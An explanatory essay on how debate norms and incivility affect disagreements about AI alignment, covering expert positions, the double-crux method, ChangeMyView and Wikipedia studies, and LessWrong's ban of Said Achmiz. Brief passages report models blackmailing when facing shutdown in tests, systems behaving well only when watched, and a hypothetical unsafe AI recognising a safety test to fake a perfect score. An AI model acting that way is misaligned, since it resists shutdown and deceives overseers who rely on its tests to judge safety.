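# How debate norms and incivility affect disagreements about AI alignment

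## What the disagreements are about and what would count as progress

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. Developers can specify a goal badly, so that the system earns its reward without doing what anyone wanted. Training can also produce a system that behaves well only when people are checking. People catch many such failures by reading what a model did, which gets harder as the work exceeds what they can follow. The most severe concern is existential risk from AI, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

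Experts disagree widely about the size of that chance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. People with views like these have argued for years, sometimes patiently and sometimes with open contempt. Whether their manner of arguing makes any difference depends partly on what they are arguing about.

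### Three questions

The oldest dispute is over how hard alignment is. The disagreement can be narrow, as two essays by researchers at the AI company Anthropic show. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, uses a scale of difficulty that places the steam engine near the easy end, the Apollo programme well above it, and the P versus NP problem of theoretical computer science higher still. Hubinger thought the models of the time were fairly well aligned but saw little evidence against alignment being as hard as Apollo, because the hard parts had not yet arrived. These include overseeing systems smarter than their overseers and training AI on long-running tasks in the real world, where gathering money and influence helps.

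Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, is more hopeful. Leike reports that simple additions to the training data cut one family of bad behaviour, including blackmail by models facing shutdown, to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. Leike agrees that aligning superhuman systems is unsolved, but thinks people need not do it directly. Leike thinks they need an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and whose work they can still read, and that this AI can do the rest. Hubinger also likes this plan, but doubts that it avoids the hard problems, since making that AI trustworthy might require solving some of them. The two essays differ mostly on this point.

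Evidence settles less here than an outsider might expect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nobody can have decisive evidence either way before sufficiently capable systems exist. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that a safety claim requires showing that a system will not fail catastrophically, and that a long run of good behaviour is only weak evidence of this. Researchers also disagree about how much of this weaker evidence to expect. That dispute is central to *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and its best-known pessimist. Christiano grants that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but denies that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it.

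How much they can learn depends on how much time they have, and therefore on how fast capabilities grow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and it may be gradual or abrupt. Forecasts of an abrupt takeoff usually assume a feedback loop in which AI does AI research and so produces better AI researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen described much the same path for AI, from coding assistant to autonomous developer. The forecasts diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The team had invited 182 people and found many of the 25 through work on self-improving AI, so the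 sample probably leans towards people who take the feedback loop seriously.

People also disagree about what to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and says governments should therefore prepare for a long one. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about regulatory "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response when an AI developer crosses them. Almost all of them favoured more transparency, which suggests that people can agree on a measure even when they disagree about the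 danger.

Answers to the three questions tend to go together. In Field's survey of 111 people with AI training or experience, those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could just switch it off, that others overstate catastrophic risk, and that more capable AI should come soon. An opposing group expected AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and wanted more caution. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, so the survey is poor evidence of how common each view is. The links between beliefs matter more for anyone trying to change a person's mind, because someone who gives up one belief may have to revise several.

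In one study, disputes about existential risk from AI were more often about facts and forecasts than about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning clashes that would remain if the others went away. Some 40% concerned what causes what, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values. In one pair, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, and four of their clashes follow from their disagreement over a single forecast, whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace.

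The sample consists of one host's guests, and most of the paired speakers were not responding to each other. The result is still mildly encouraging, because evidence can in principle change a forecast in a way that it cannot change a value. But *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a personal wiki, expresses frustration that the disputants rely on a handful of examples, such as humans compared with chimpanzees, and that what remains is often a difference of intuition that other people cannot examine.

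### Where the arguing happens

Much of the technical argument takes place on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a far more selective site run by the same team. The Alignment Forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, from about 2021, puts the membership at 50 to 100 people, who can post and comment without review. Everyone else submits work and may wait a few days for a decision, or posts on LessWrong and hopes that a member promotes it. The restriction was needed to attract researchers. In a discussion titled *The alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, one of the people who set up the site recalls that researchers almost universally refused to take part in an open online forum because the quality of such forums is so low.

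On social media, the audience is larger, replies arrive within minutes, and moderators look for abuse more than for bad arguments. On podcasts and stages, a host chooses the speakers and decides who talks when. Speakers have seconds to answer, and the audience mostly cannot interrupt. Research projects are the slowest venue. A few participants work for weeks or months under rules that organisers set, and the audience sees only the result. Some are adversarial collaborations, in which opponents work together to design a test, a forecast or a text and publish the outcome.

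### Cruxes

A crux is a claim that would change a person's mind about the main question if they changed their mind about the claim. A double crux is a crux that both sides share, and the term also refers to the practice of searching for one together. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed the practice, and Duncan Sabien's essay *Double crux* (2017) explained it to the public. Two people who disagree about A look for a statement B that they also disagree about, where both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A".

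Real beliefs are rarely all-or-nothing, so this invented example uses probabilities. Mara and Tom disagree about whether developers will succeed in aligning the first AI far more capable than people. They find a narrower question: by 2030, will AI researchers working under human review produce an alignment method that outside teams cannot break? Both think the chance of success is 90% if the answer is yes and 20% if it is no. But Mara thinks the probability of a yes is 80%, while Tom thinks it is 10%.

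| | Mara's chance of success | Tom's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows the answer | 76% | 27% |
| If the answer is yes | 90% | 90% |
| If the answer is no | 20% | 20% |

The first row weights the two cases by how likely each person thinks they are. This gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 for Mara and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 for Tom. Their 49-point gap equals their 70-point gap on the narrow question multiplied by the difference its answer makes (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7). Their whole disagreement therefore comes from the narrow question, and either answer to it would end the disagreement.

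Now suppose Tom thinks even a successful method would barely help, and puts the chance at 25% after a yes instead of 90%. The question is then a crux for Mara alone. A yes moves her to 90%, and the gap between them *grows* from about 56 points to 65. The same thing may happen in many arguments where one side produces evidence and the other is unmoved, without anyone being stubborn.

In the later handbook chapter *Double Crux*, Sabien counts the method as successful once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if B is unresolved. According to the chapter, ordinary arguments seldom get that far because someone who wants to win has a reason to hide the crux, for instance among eleven lesser points, so that the opponent wastes effort on the wrong ones. Sabien calls the technique preliminary and says it had not yet been formally studied. One early reader of the 2017 essay suspected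 that the crux itself matters little, and that when the method works, it does so by giving people something to do other than try to win.

### Incivility, bluntness and adversarial format

Complaints about the tone of a debate often conflate three things that can occur separately. Incivility means insults, contempt, mockery or attacks on motives. Bluntness means criticizing a claim without softening the criticism. In an adversarial format, each side argues for its own position, usually before an audience.

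Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky is blunt, but it is specific enough for Yudkowsky to know exactly what to answer. Christiano writes that Yudkowsky "often equivocates" between two claims, then states both and says which one is wrong. If he had added that only a crank could confuse the two, the addition would have been uncivil and would have carried no information about alignment. A rough test is to delete the offending phrase and see whether any claim about the subject is lost. Remarks about motives are harder to judge. It is a fact, and sometimes a relevant one, that a speaker holds shares in an AI company, but saying that the speaker therefore does not believe their own argument is an attack on motives.

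The philosopher Trudy Govier drew a similar distinction between opposition and hostility, which Hundleby discusses in *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries*. Govier's "minimal adversariality" means only taking an opposing position, which controversy requires. "Ancillary adversariality" is the culture of aggression that often accompanies it. Govier relies on politeness to guard against this aggression, but Hundleby argues that politeness is not enough.

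Competitive debate formats, insults and blunt criticism need to be distinguished because the harm they do, if any, would come about in different ways. A format that rewards winning gives people a reason to hide their cruxes, even if they are courteous. An insult threatens a person's standing as capable and decent, and the psychological research that Sabien cites finds that people become defensive and reason worse under such threats. Blunt criticism may pose the same threat, or it may just save time. Addressing one problem therefore doesn't necessarily address the others, since banning insults leaves the format unchanged and people can still be rude when a joint project replaces a debate.

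### Five outcomes and a cost

An exchange about alignment can achieve several things, and five of them are concrete enough for an outsider to look for:

1. A participant's belief changes. The best evidence is a probability that the person stated before and after.
2. The participants identify a shared crux, so that both can say what would change their minds.
3. They fix a prediction that can come out wrong. To do so they must operationalise the dispute, which means restating a vague claim so that observers can later agree whether it came true. Sabien retells a story from the CIA of the 1950s, where analysts had all signed up to the phrase "serious possibility" and turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80%.
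4. They agree on a joint text, which commits both sides to the same words about what they share and where they part.
5. Onlookers' beliefs change. Koçak and colleagues think that a map of a dispute may help observers and policymakers even where it does not help the disputants.

Some of these outcomes can occur without the others. Mara and Tom could achieve the second and third in an afternoon without either moving a point on the main question until 2030. A debater can persuade the audience without changing the opponent's mind at all. The fifth outcome needs more care than the rest because an audience can move towards the better speaker as easily as towards the better argument.

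Any gains have to be weighed against the loss of people who leave the discussion. This loss is easy to miss because people seldom announce that they are leaving, and those who never joined leave no trace. Someone did ask the researchers who refused to join an open forum, but that is rare. Departures can even look like success, because if dissenters leave, the people who stay will agree more than before even though nobody has learned anything.

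That is one reason not to count agreement by itself as progress. Agreement can be useful. A treaty would need consensus on the conditions under which AI development could safely continue, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expresses the hope that dialogue between experts will speed this up. But people can also agree on something false. Mara and Tom would both jump to 90% if the outside teams failed to break the method, and both would be wrong to if the method had a flaw that no human reviewer could see. A reader of Sabien's chapter described a similar case, in which people with no medical training tried to settle whether a surgeon was cutting correctly by searching their own beliefs for cruxes, when they should have opened a textbook.

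Checks by people who took no part in reaching an agreement guard against shared error, but alignment research seems to have few of them. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and ten are too few to establish the true rate, which has a statistical upper bound of about 28%. Even at that rate, most of the field's published claims would lack an outside check, and agreement among the people who made them would be little evidence that they are right.

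## What experiments show about rudeness and changing minds online

Much of the research on how people change their minds in online arguments draws on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users say publicly when a reply has changed their view, which people seldom do elsewhere. Someone posts an opinion with at least 500 characters of reasoning, and strangers argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with the Greek letter delta and explains what changed. The forum opened in January 2013 and had over 3 million users by March 2023, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023).

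### Which replies change a view

*Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) examined about 20,600 ChangeMyView discussions from 2013 to 2015. Posters changed their view in about 30% of the discussions where they joined in and challengers wrote at least ten replies. The rate is probably lower elsewhere, because people who post on ChangeMyView accept in advance that they may be wrong.

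Challengers who exchanged a few replies with the poster succeeded more often than those who wrote only one, but longer exchanges rarely succeeded. Those who wrote five replies succeeded about once in 3,000 attempts, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did. This doesn't prove that long arguments are useless, because a successful reply usually ends the exchange. Most long exchanges are therefore ones in which several replies had already failed.

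Posters who faced more challengers were more likely to change their view. The variety of arguments seems to explain this better than the number of people arguing, because within a single line of argument, one challenger changed the poster's view more often than several did.

To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired each winning line of argument with a losing one from the same discussion that used similar words, so that the two probably made similar points. Winning replies tended to be longer, and length alone predicted the winner in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Measures of how much a reply's vocabulary overlapped with the poster's predicted the winner in 65%. Winning replies used fewer of the poster's content words, which suggests that they brought in something new.

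Winning replies also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". But this is a raw count, and long replies contain more of almost everything, so Tan and colleagues cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The difference in hedging was then no longer significant, but calmer vocabulary and links to outside sources were still more common in winning replies. Cutting text can also hide a real effect, so whether hedging helps remains uncertain. None of these comparisons shows what caused a poster to change their mind.

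Ten years later, in *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used a language model to label replies to 3,051 of the forum's posts with ten strategies, then estimated how each strategy related to the chance of a delta. Concession and compromise had the largest positive coefficient (+0.86), followed by empathy (+0.39). The coefficients were negative for deflecting or changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37), and slightly negative for logical reasoning and evidence (−0.16).

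The result for concession conflicts with *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (2018), which compared winning and losing comments, partly using human labels, and found that concessions did not increase persuasion. The two studies may differ in what they count as concession, since the 2026 category also includes offering compromises and finding common ground. Challengers may also concede more readily to a poster who is already changing their mind, in which case the concession results from the persuasion rather than causing it.

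The result for evidence is also odd, because it seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding about links and with 2018 work by Priniski and Horne. According to *On the Relation Between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit* (2022), that work suggested that factual evidence helps to change minds on the forum. Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that their label may have included replies that mentioned evidence without using it well.

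*The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022), which sorted comments by their dominant pattern of argument, also supports the finding about frontal challenges. Comments that mainly disputed relevance and presumptions were 42% less likely to change a view than comments that mainly gave causes and examples, and disputing relevance did badly on subjects as different as gun control and religion. Alignment researchers often have to argue about presumptions because they disagree about which analogies and assumptions to allow, but they could add an example of what would go differently if the presumption were wrong.

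These findings apply only partly to expert disputes. A ChangeMyView poster has asked strangers for objections and loses little by accepting one, while an alignment researcher may be defending a forecast that colleagues have known about for years. Deltas are also a crude measure, since someone who goes from "AI will certainly kill everyone" to "AI will probably kill everyone" can award the same mark as someone who abandons the view.

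### Rude comments and their readers

ChangeMyView offers little evidence about insults because its moderators enforce good faith. Freeborn and colleagues grouped personal attacks with emotional language and rhetorical questions. They found that this category was rare, and they found no clear relation between it and changed views.

Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014), in *The “Nasty Effect”*, directly tested how rude comments affect people who only read them. They showed a representative sample of the US population a balanced blog post about nanosilver, tiny silver particles that kill bacteria but may contaminate water. KPBS (2013), a public broadcaster, reports a sample of more than 1,000 people, while the Journal of Young Investigators' *Online “trolls” make readers sour toward science* reports about 2,000. Half of the readers saw polite comments under the post and half saw rude ones,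 such as "Wonder how much taxpayer cash went into this 'deep' study?" Both sets of comments ranged from supportive to sceptical, according to Daum, in *Online commenters and ‘the nasty effect’*, so the experiment varied the tone but kept the range of opinions the same.

The rude comments polarized readers. Among those who saw them, strong supporters of nanotechnology reported lower risk, and highly religious readers reported higher risk than less religious ones. Anderson and colleagues chose an unfamiliar technology because people who know little about a subject tend to fall back on their values. They thought familiarity might weaken the effect, but *On Online Trolls and Blogs* (2013), a summary of the results, reports that it made no significant difference.

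A 2020 replication at the University of Zurich, *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the 'nasty effect' exist?"), found no effect for nanotechnology but did find one for nuclear power that depended on readers' prior attitudes. The original reasoning would suggest the reverse, since nuclear power is far more familiar. But the study had only 162 participants, or about 80 for each technology, so it can't rule out an effect for nanotechnology, and the nuclear result could be a fluke.

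Rudeness doesn't necessarily make an argument less persuasive. Vargiu et al. (2024) asked 1,340 people in Switzerland and 1,820 in the United States for their opinion on a controversial political issue, gave them civil or uncivil arguments about it, and asked again. They had expected incivility to weaken the arguments, but it did not reliably do so.

Experimenters usually choose obvious rudeness, such as name-calling and obscenities. Experts more often write condescending asides, which some readers find contemptuous and others find funny. *Incivility Does Not Exist* (2025), a study of political campaigns, argues that incivility is a matter of perception, so researchers need to ask what makes people see it. If so, a rude remark in a technical dispute might affect the target's friends and go unnoticed by everyone else.

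### How civil arguments turn hostile

Wikipedia's editors discuss changes to articles on public talk pages, and their shared task gives them a reason to stay polite. For *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Zhang, Chang and colleagues collected 635 matched pairs of these conversations. Both conversations in a pair began civilly on the same talk page, but in one of them, either the first or second speaker later made a personal attack.

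The conversations that led to an attack were more likely to open with a direct question ("Why's there no mention of it?") or a sentence beginning with "you". Those that stayed civil were more likely to open with a greeting, thanks or a hedge. When the eventual attacker spoke first, the other speaker was also unusually likely to answer with "you", perhaps pushing back at a hint of aggression.

Politeness and the type of opening only weakly predict which conversations will go wrong. Given pairs in which one conversation went wrong and the other didn't, a statistical model using these signs picked the right one 61.6% of the time. Human judges were right 72% of the time on a sample, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. A forceful opening may also come from annoyance that was already there, so softening it might change nothing. Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, and presumably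 most blunt questions there do no harm. The study therefore gives little reason to ask experts to stop being direct.

Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, ran an experiment with 667 people in the United States, recruited through a site for paid online tasks. Participants first took a quiz that was either easy or nearly impossible, and the hard quiz put people in a bad mood. They then commented on an article about the 2016 Democratic primary. The article's first three comments were either hostile or harmless.

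Two judges who did not know which conditions a post came from then labelled the posts. They counted 35% as trolling when the quiz was easy and the first comments harmless, and 68% when the quiz was hard and the comments hostile. The figure was just under half when only one of the two triggers was present. The hard quiz raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and the hostile comments raised them by 68%. The judges' definition included sarcasm and off-topic remarks as well as insults, which helps explain why even the lowest figure is so high.

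Cheng and colleagues also examined 16.5 million comments on CNN's website, where readers could flag abusive ones. About a quarter of the flagged comments came from users with no earlier flags. Among users with clean records, those flagged in one discussion were about twice as likely to be flagged for their next comment in a different discussion as similar users who had not been flagged (4.6% versus 2.1%). The risk was highest when they posted again within five minutes, although this may be because people with more self-control wait longer.

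The CNN data and the experiment are good evidence that much hostility comes from circumstances and not only from hostile people. Experts who write under their own names have more reason to restrain themselves than anonymous commenters. But they also meet the same opponents repeatedly, so a bad mood has more chances to carry over from one thread to the next.

If earlier comments set the tone, moderators can try to reduce incivility by changing which comments people see first, without deleting any. *Resolving the Ethical Tension* found that placing uncivil comments in the middle of a list made later users less likely to write uncivil comments themselves.

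Reforming people who write rude comments looks harder. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues ran a field experiment with seven large Reddit communities in 2023 and 2024. They invited people whose comments had just been removed for toxicity to discuss their behaviour with a chatbot, and 893 of about 7,400 accepted. The researchers assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation.

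The first chatbots asked people why they had written the comment, and 29% of the conversations contained hostility. Later versions asked broader questions, such as what makes an online conversation productive. The share of conversations with hostility fell to 11%, and the share with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%. But the researchers had also changed the invitation, and only 9% of people accepted the new one, compared with 20% before, so the later group may have been easier to talk to.

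None of the chatbots significantly reduced toxic behaviour over the following four weeks, even though some participants expressed remorse or promised to do better. The conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side, and the chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Still, the result suggests that gracious remarks at the end of an argument about AI may not mean that people will behave differently afterwards.

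### Conceding to a rival

Pride is a common explanation for why opponents rarely concede. A person who concedes to a rival may lose face, meaning their standing with others as competent and consistent. If losing face matters a lot to people, they should concede more easily to an opponent who is not a rival, and perhaps most easily to a machine. Two experiments published in 2025 are relevant to this prediction.

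In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States spent about ten minutes debating questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, then guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

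Participants who guessed that their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with that opponent. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 83%, so the true increase could be close to zero. The result is also only a correlation, because participants formed their own guesses. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to give way when they haven't lost to another person, or that they may have found the arguments unusually well written and concluded that a machine wrote them.

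The randomised comparison gives little support to the face-saving idea. When GPT-4 had no information about its opponent, the odds of greater agreement were 21.9% higher than with a human, but the interval runs from 16% lower to 77% higher. Participants recognised GPT-4 about three times in four, so a strong reluctance to concede to humans might have produced a clear gap, but the interval is too wide to rule out such a reluctance. GPT-4 also wrote differently from people, so even a clear result would be hard to interpret. It did clearly better than humans only when it had details such as the participant's age, education and politics, in which case the odds were 81.2% higher than with a human.

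Participants also tended to move towards the side the researchers had told them to argue, except when they debated GPT-4 with access to their personal details. Every participant took part in a debate, so the experiment can't separate the effect of arguing for a position from the effect of hearing the other side. Experts who defend their own published views on a stage have more reason to resist changing their minds than people who were randomly assigned a position minutes earlier.

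In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 participants each described a conspiracy theory that they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts would reject. They then had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief with facts and evidence. They rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told either that they were talking to an AI or that they were talking to an "expert".

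Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference. The study left out people whose confidence started below 50, so part of the fall may come from people whose first rating happened to be higher than usual. That would affect both groups equally, so the comparison between labels would still be valid.

The comparison is still an imperfect test of whether people mind conceding to a human. In closing comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly took their partner for a person and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not differ significantly between these two sets of participants. But the word "expert" also lends authority, which could have offset any reluctance to concede.

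Boissin and colleagues show that people can shift their views toward those of someone they believe is human when the conversation is calm and full of evidence, but a patient expert in a private chat is not a rival. Salvi and colleagues' participants faced an opponent, but the opponent was anonymous and they would never meet again. No one in either experiment had to concede to a known rival in front of colleagues. A direct test would keep the arguments the same and randomly vary whether the opponent is a rival and whether anyone is watching. Face-saving is a plausible explanation of why experts don't concede, but these experiments do little to confirm it.

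### Effects on participants, readers and those who leave

A direct challenge can backfire for reasons other than pride. Freeborn and colleagues point out that what a piece of evidence means to a person depends on their other beliefs. Suppose Mara and Tom, from the earlier example, both give an AI system a 50% chance of being safe. The system then passes a safety test without a fault.

Mara and Tom agree that if the test is sound, a safe system has a 90% chance of a perfect score and an unsafe one has a 30% chance. They also agree that if systems can recognise the test, an unsafe one can fake a perfect score 90% of the time, while a safe one makes ordinary mistakes and gets a perfect score only 60% of the time. But Mara is 90% confident that the test is sound, and Tom is only 10% confident.

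| | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a perfect score if the system is safe | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63 |
| Chance of a perfect score if it is unsafe | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.84 |
| Belief that it is safe, after the test | 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.36) = 71% | 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.84) = 43% |

Mara and Tom started in agreement, saw the same result, and ended 28 points apart, though neither made a mistake. Mara can't close the gap by pressing the result on Tom, however politely. They need to discuss whether systems can recognise the test. Freeborn and colleagues suggest that concession and empathy help by bringing background beliefs like this one closer together, including beliefs about whether the speaker is trustworthy. The ChangeMyView data are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

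Rudeness seems to affect readers' opinions of people more reliably than their opinions about facts. Egelhofer, Seeger and Binder (*The effects of witnessing harassment of scientists on public perceptions of science*) showed in an experiment with 1,246 participants that abusive comments about scientists lowered readers' trust in the scientists attacked, but not in scientists generally or in scientific information. *Polarized Populists* found that character attacks in US campaign messages increased hostility between supporters of the two parties, compared with positive messages.

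Together with Vargiu et al.'s results, this suggests that debaters have an incentive to insult their opponents, because the insulter may lose little persuasive power while the target loses some of the audience's trust. The evidence comes from separate experiments on members of the public, and people who choose to attend a debate on AI risk may react differently.

The evidence is thinnest on who keeps taking part, partly because some of these studies could not have detected anyone leaving. Cheng and colleagues required every participant to post at least one comment, so nobody could stay silent. Foote and colleagues note that researchers commonly define toxic comments as those "likely to make someone leave a discussion", but the software that scores toxicity is trained on people's ratings of comments, not on records of who left. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research on antisocial behaviour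 and user retention, including a study of the gender gap among Wikipedia's contributors.

In the study by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5% of the people assigned to talk to an "expert" dropped out, compared with 42.7% of those assigned to an acknowledged AI. The main result held even assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind. But since the researchers assigned the labels at random, the "expert" label itself probably drove some people away. They may have disliked the idea of arguing with a human authority. If fear of losing face makes people avoid an argument altogether, researchers can't detect that effect by studying only those who stay.

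A forum can also seem to make its users more persuasive because the less persuasive ones leave. On ChangeMyView, users who made more attempts to change someone's view had a higher success rate. But when Tan and colleagues followed users with at least 16 attempts, they found no improvement over time. The frequent challengers may have been better from the start, while less successful ones gave up sooner. Experienced users may also have taken on harder cases, which could hide any improvement.

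Dissenters may have particular reason to leave a forum where most members agree. *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias* (Buder et al., 2023) reports three experiments with 320 students in Germany. Participants were more likely to reply to a comment the more it conflicted with their own attitude, especially when the discussion favored their views. A lone critic on such a forum can therefore expect many replies at once, even if all of them are courteous. The volume of criticism, as well as its tone, may contribute to an author's decision to stop posting on LessWrong.

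## How LessWrong moderates harsh criticism

On LessWrong, a dispute over how much criticism authors should have to put up with came to focus on one commenter, Said Achmiz. Achmiz asked authors for definitions and examples, told them when their answers fell short, and rarely let a point go. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, banned him for three years. Habryka objected more to implied contempt than to open insults, so people can disagree about whether Achmiz was uncivil or just blunt. The dispute was not about alignment specifically, but much of the alignment debate takes place on LessWrong under the same rules.

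### Eight years of warnings

LessWrong's moderators first warned Said Achmiz in about 2017, after he replied to a post asking why the double crux technique wasn't more popular. He wrote that its origin at the Center for Applied Rationality was "an anti-endorsement". This account comes from *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (Davis 2026), an 18,000-word case against the ban by Zack Davis, a friend of Achmiz. The moderators' side and most of the chronology come from *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka 2025).

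The moderators told Achmiz to change his manner or face a ban. He replied that commenting wouldn't be worth the effort if he had to take as much care over tone as they wanted. He kept commenting in the same manner, and they didn't ban him. In 2018 the moderator Ben Pace gave him an official warning for demanding a lot of explanation from authors and offering little in return.

In 2023, Achmiz came into conflict with Duncan Sabien, who had introduced double crux to the public. Sabien wanted stricter moderation, and in particular for moderators to correct misrepresentations within about a day. His post "Killing Socrates" attacked a style of commenting that readers recognised as Achmiz's, although it didn't name him. Achmiz could not reply under it because Sabien had barred him from commenting.

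Raymond Arnold, another moderator, spent about 40 hours on the case in one week. Arnold wrote that Achmiz and Sabien were both fairly law-abiding, but were trying to be good citizens of "another country" that the team did not want to build. Arnold suspended both until they agreed to terms. For the next three months, Achmiz could make only three comments per post per week. *LW Moderation*, Raemon and Ravid's index of the site's moderation posts, lists Sabien's account as inactive.

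Habryka says Achmiz's behavior improved for a few months and then reverted. In the summer of 2025, an author barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz raised the matter on his own page, where, according to Habryka, he and others called the author a coward. LessWrong banned Achmiz from the whole site a month later.

By Habryka's counts, the four longest threads in this history total about 192,000 words. He says he had spent around 100 hours on Achmiz in almost every one of the previous seven years, and later said the announcement alone took more than 60 hours.

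### The moderators' case

Habryka thinks a forum can go wrong in two opposite ways. Its members can sneer, tearing things down without saying what is wrong with them, or they can praise everyone and avoid criticism, as people do on LinkedIn. Habryka grants that Achmiz protected LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, but accuses him of pushing it towards sneering.

Habryka describes a typical thread as starting with a question from Achmiz that looks innocent but suggests that the author has been negligent. The author writes a long answer, which Achmiz dismisses as confused or insufficient, and he treats the next answer the same way. When the author asks what standard he is applying, Achmiz replies that he is only discussing the subject and not judging anyone. By the end, the author feels that much of the site hates them and probably doesn't post again.

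Habryka guesses that answering a critical comment to readers' satisfaction takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, an author would need five hours to answer six comments that each took ten minutes to write. Habryka compares burdening authors this way to an attack that shuts down a website by flooding it with requests, because it works about equally well on good and bad posts.

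University departments have persistent questioners too, but Habryka thinks departments can deal with them. Everyone in a seminar hears the questions and the tone of voice, and someone who keeps asking things that are easily answered loses standing. On a forum, readers come and go, and few see the pattern across many threads.

This is also why he thinks replies can't solve the problem. Achmiz wrote in 2020 that "there is always an obligation by any author to respond". Moderators and authors told him in the same thread that there was no such obligation on the site, but most people never read that thread. Each new author therefore faces a question with some upvotes that seems to require an answer. Pointing out the history each time would mean gathering evidence about implied meanings and then arguing over it.

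Votes may make this worse. Habryka suspects that by the third level of replies almost nobody votes except the moderators and a few very active users who take an interest in Achmiz, and that authors therefore mistake a small group's opinion for the site's. But he doesn't look at individual votes, and says he isn't confident this happened.

He also borrows an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence gains someone *x* and moderators catch it with probability *p*, the penalty must exceed *x*/*p* to deter it. An offence caught one time in ten therefore needs a penalty more than ten times the gain. The formula leaves out false convictions, which matter a great deal here. Veiled contempt is hard to prove partly because people can easily see it where there is none, and harsher penalties make each such mistake more harmful.

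### The case against the ban

Davis argues that authors can't have the benefits of a demanding forum without the discomfort. Habryka reports that people praise LessWrong for forcing them to improve their arguments, and also complain that commenters tear apart points that don't matter. According to Davis, a forum can only force that improvement if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including on side issues. Davis also notes that, as Habryka words the complaint, people don't claim the critics are mistaken.

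To Davis, the ban seems to contradict the site's own values. Habryka says he cares about the principle that authors do not own their reputations and that being hurt by criticism does not entitle them to protection, but a few paragraphs later he describes how dejected authors feel after an exchange with Achmiz. But the contradiction is narrower than Davis suggests, because someone can believe that authors must face open criticism and still object to a critic who implies a judgment and then denies having made it.

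Davis answers that open contempt isn't allowed either. Habryka has said he could handle disdain if people expressed it openly. But when Davis described some authors' complaints as "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned that using such language in other threads would lead to a ban. The only safe course for commenters with a low opinion of an author is to say openly what is wrong with the work and leave out the scorn. That rule is reasonable, but Habryka's remark about open disdain doesn't describe it well.

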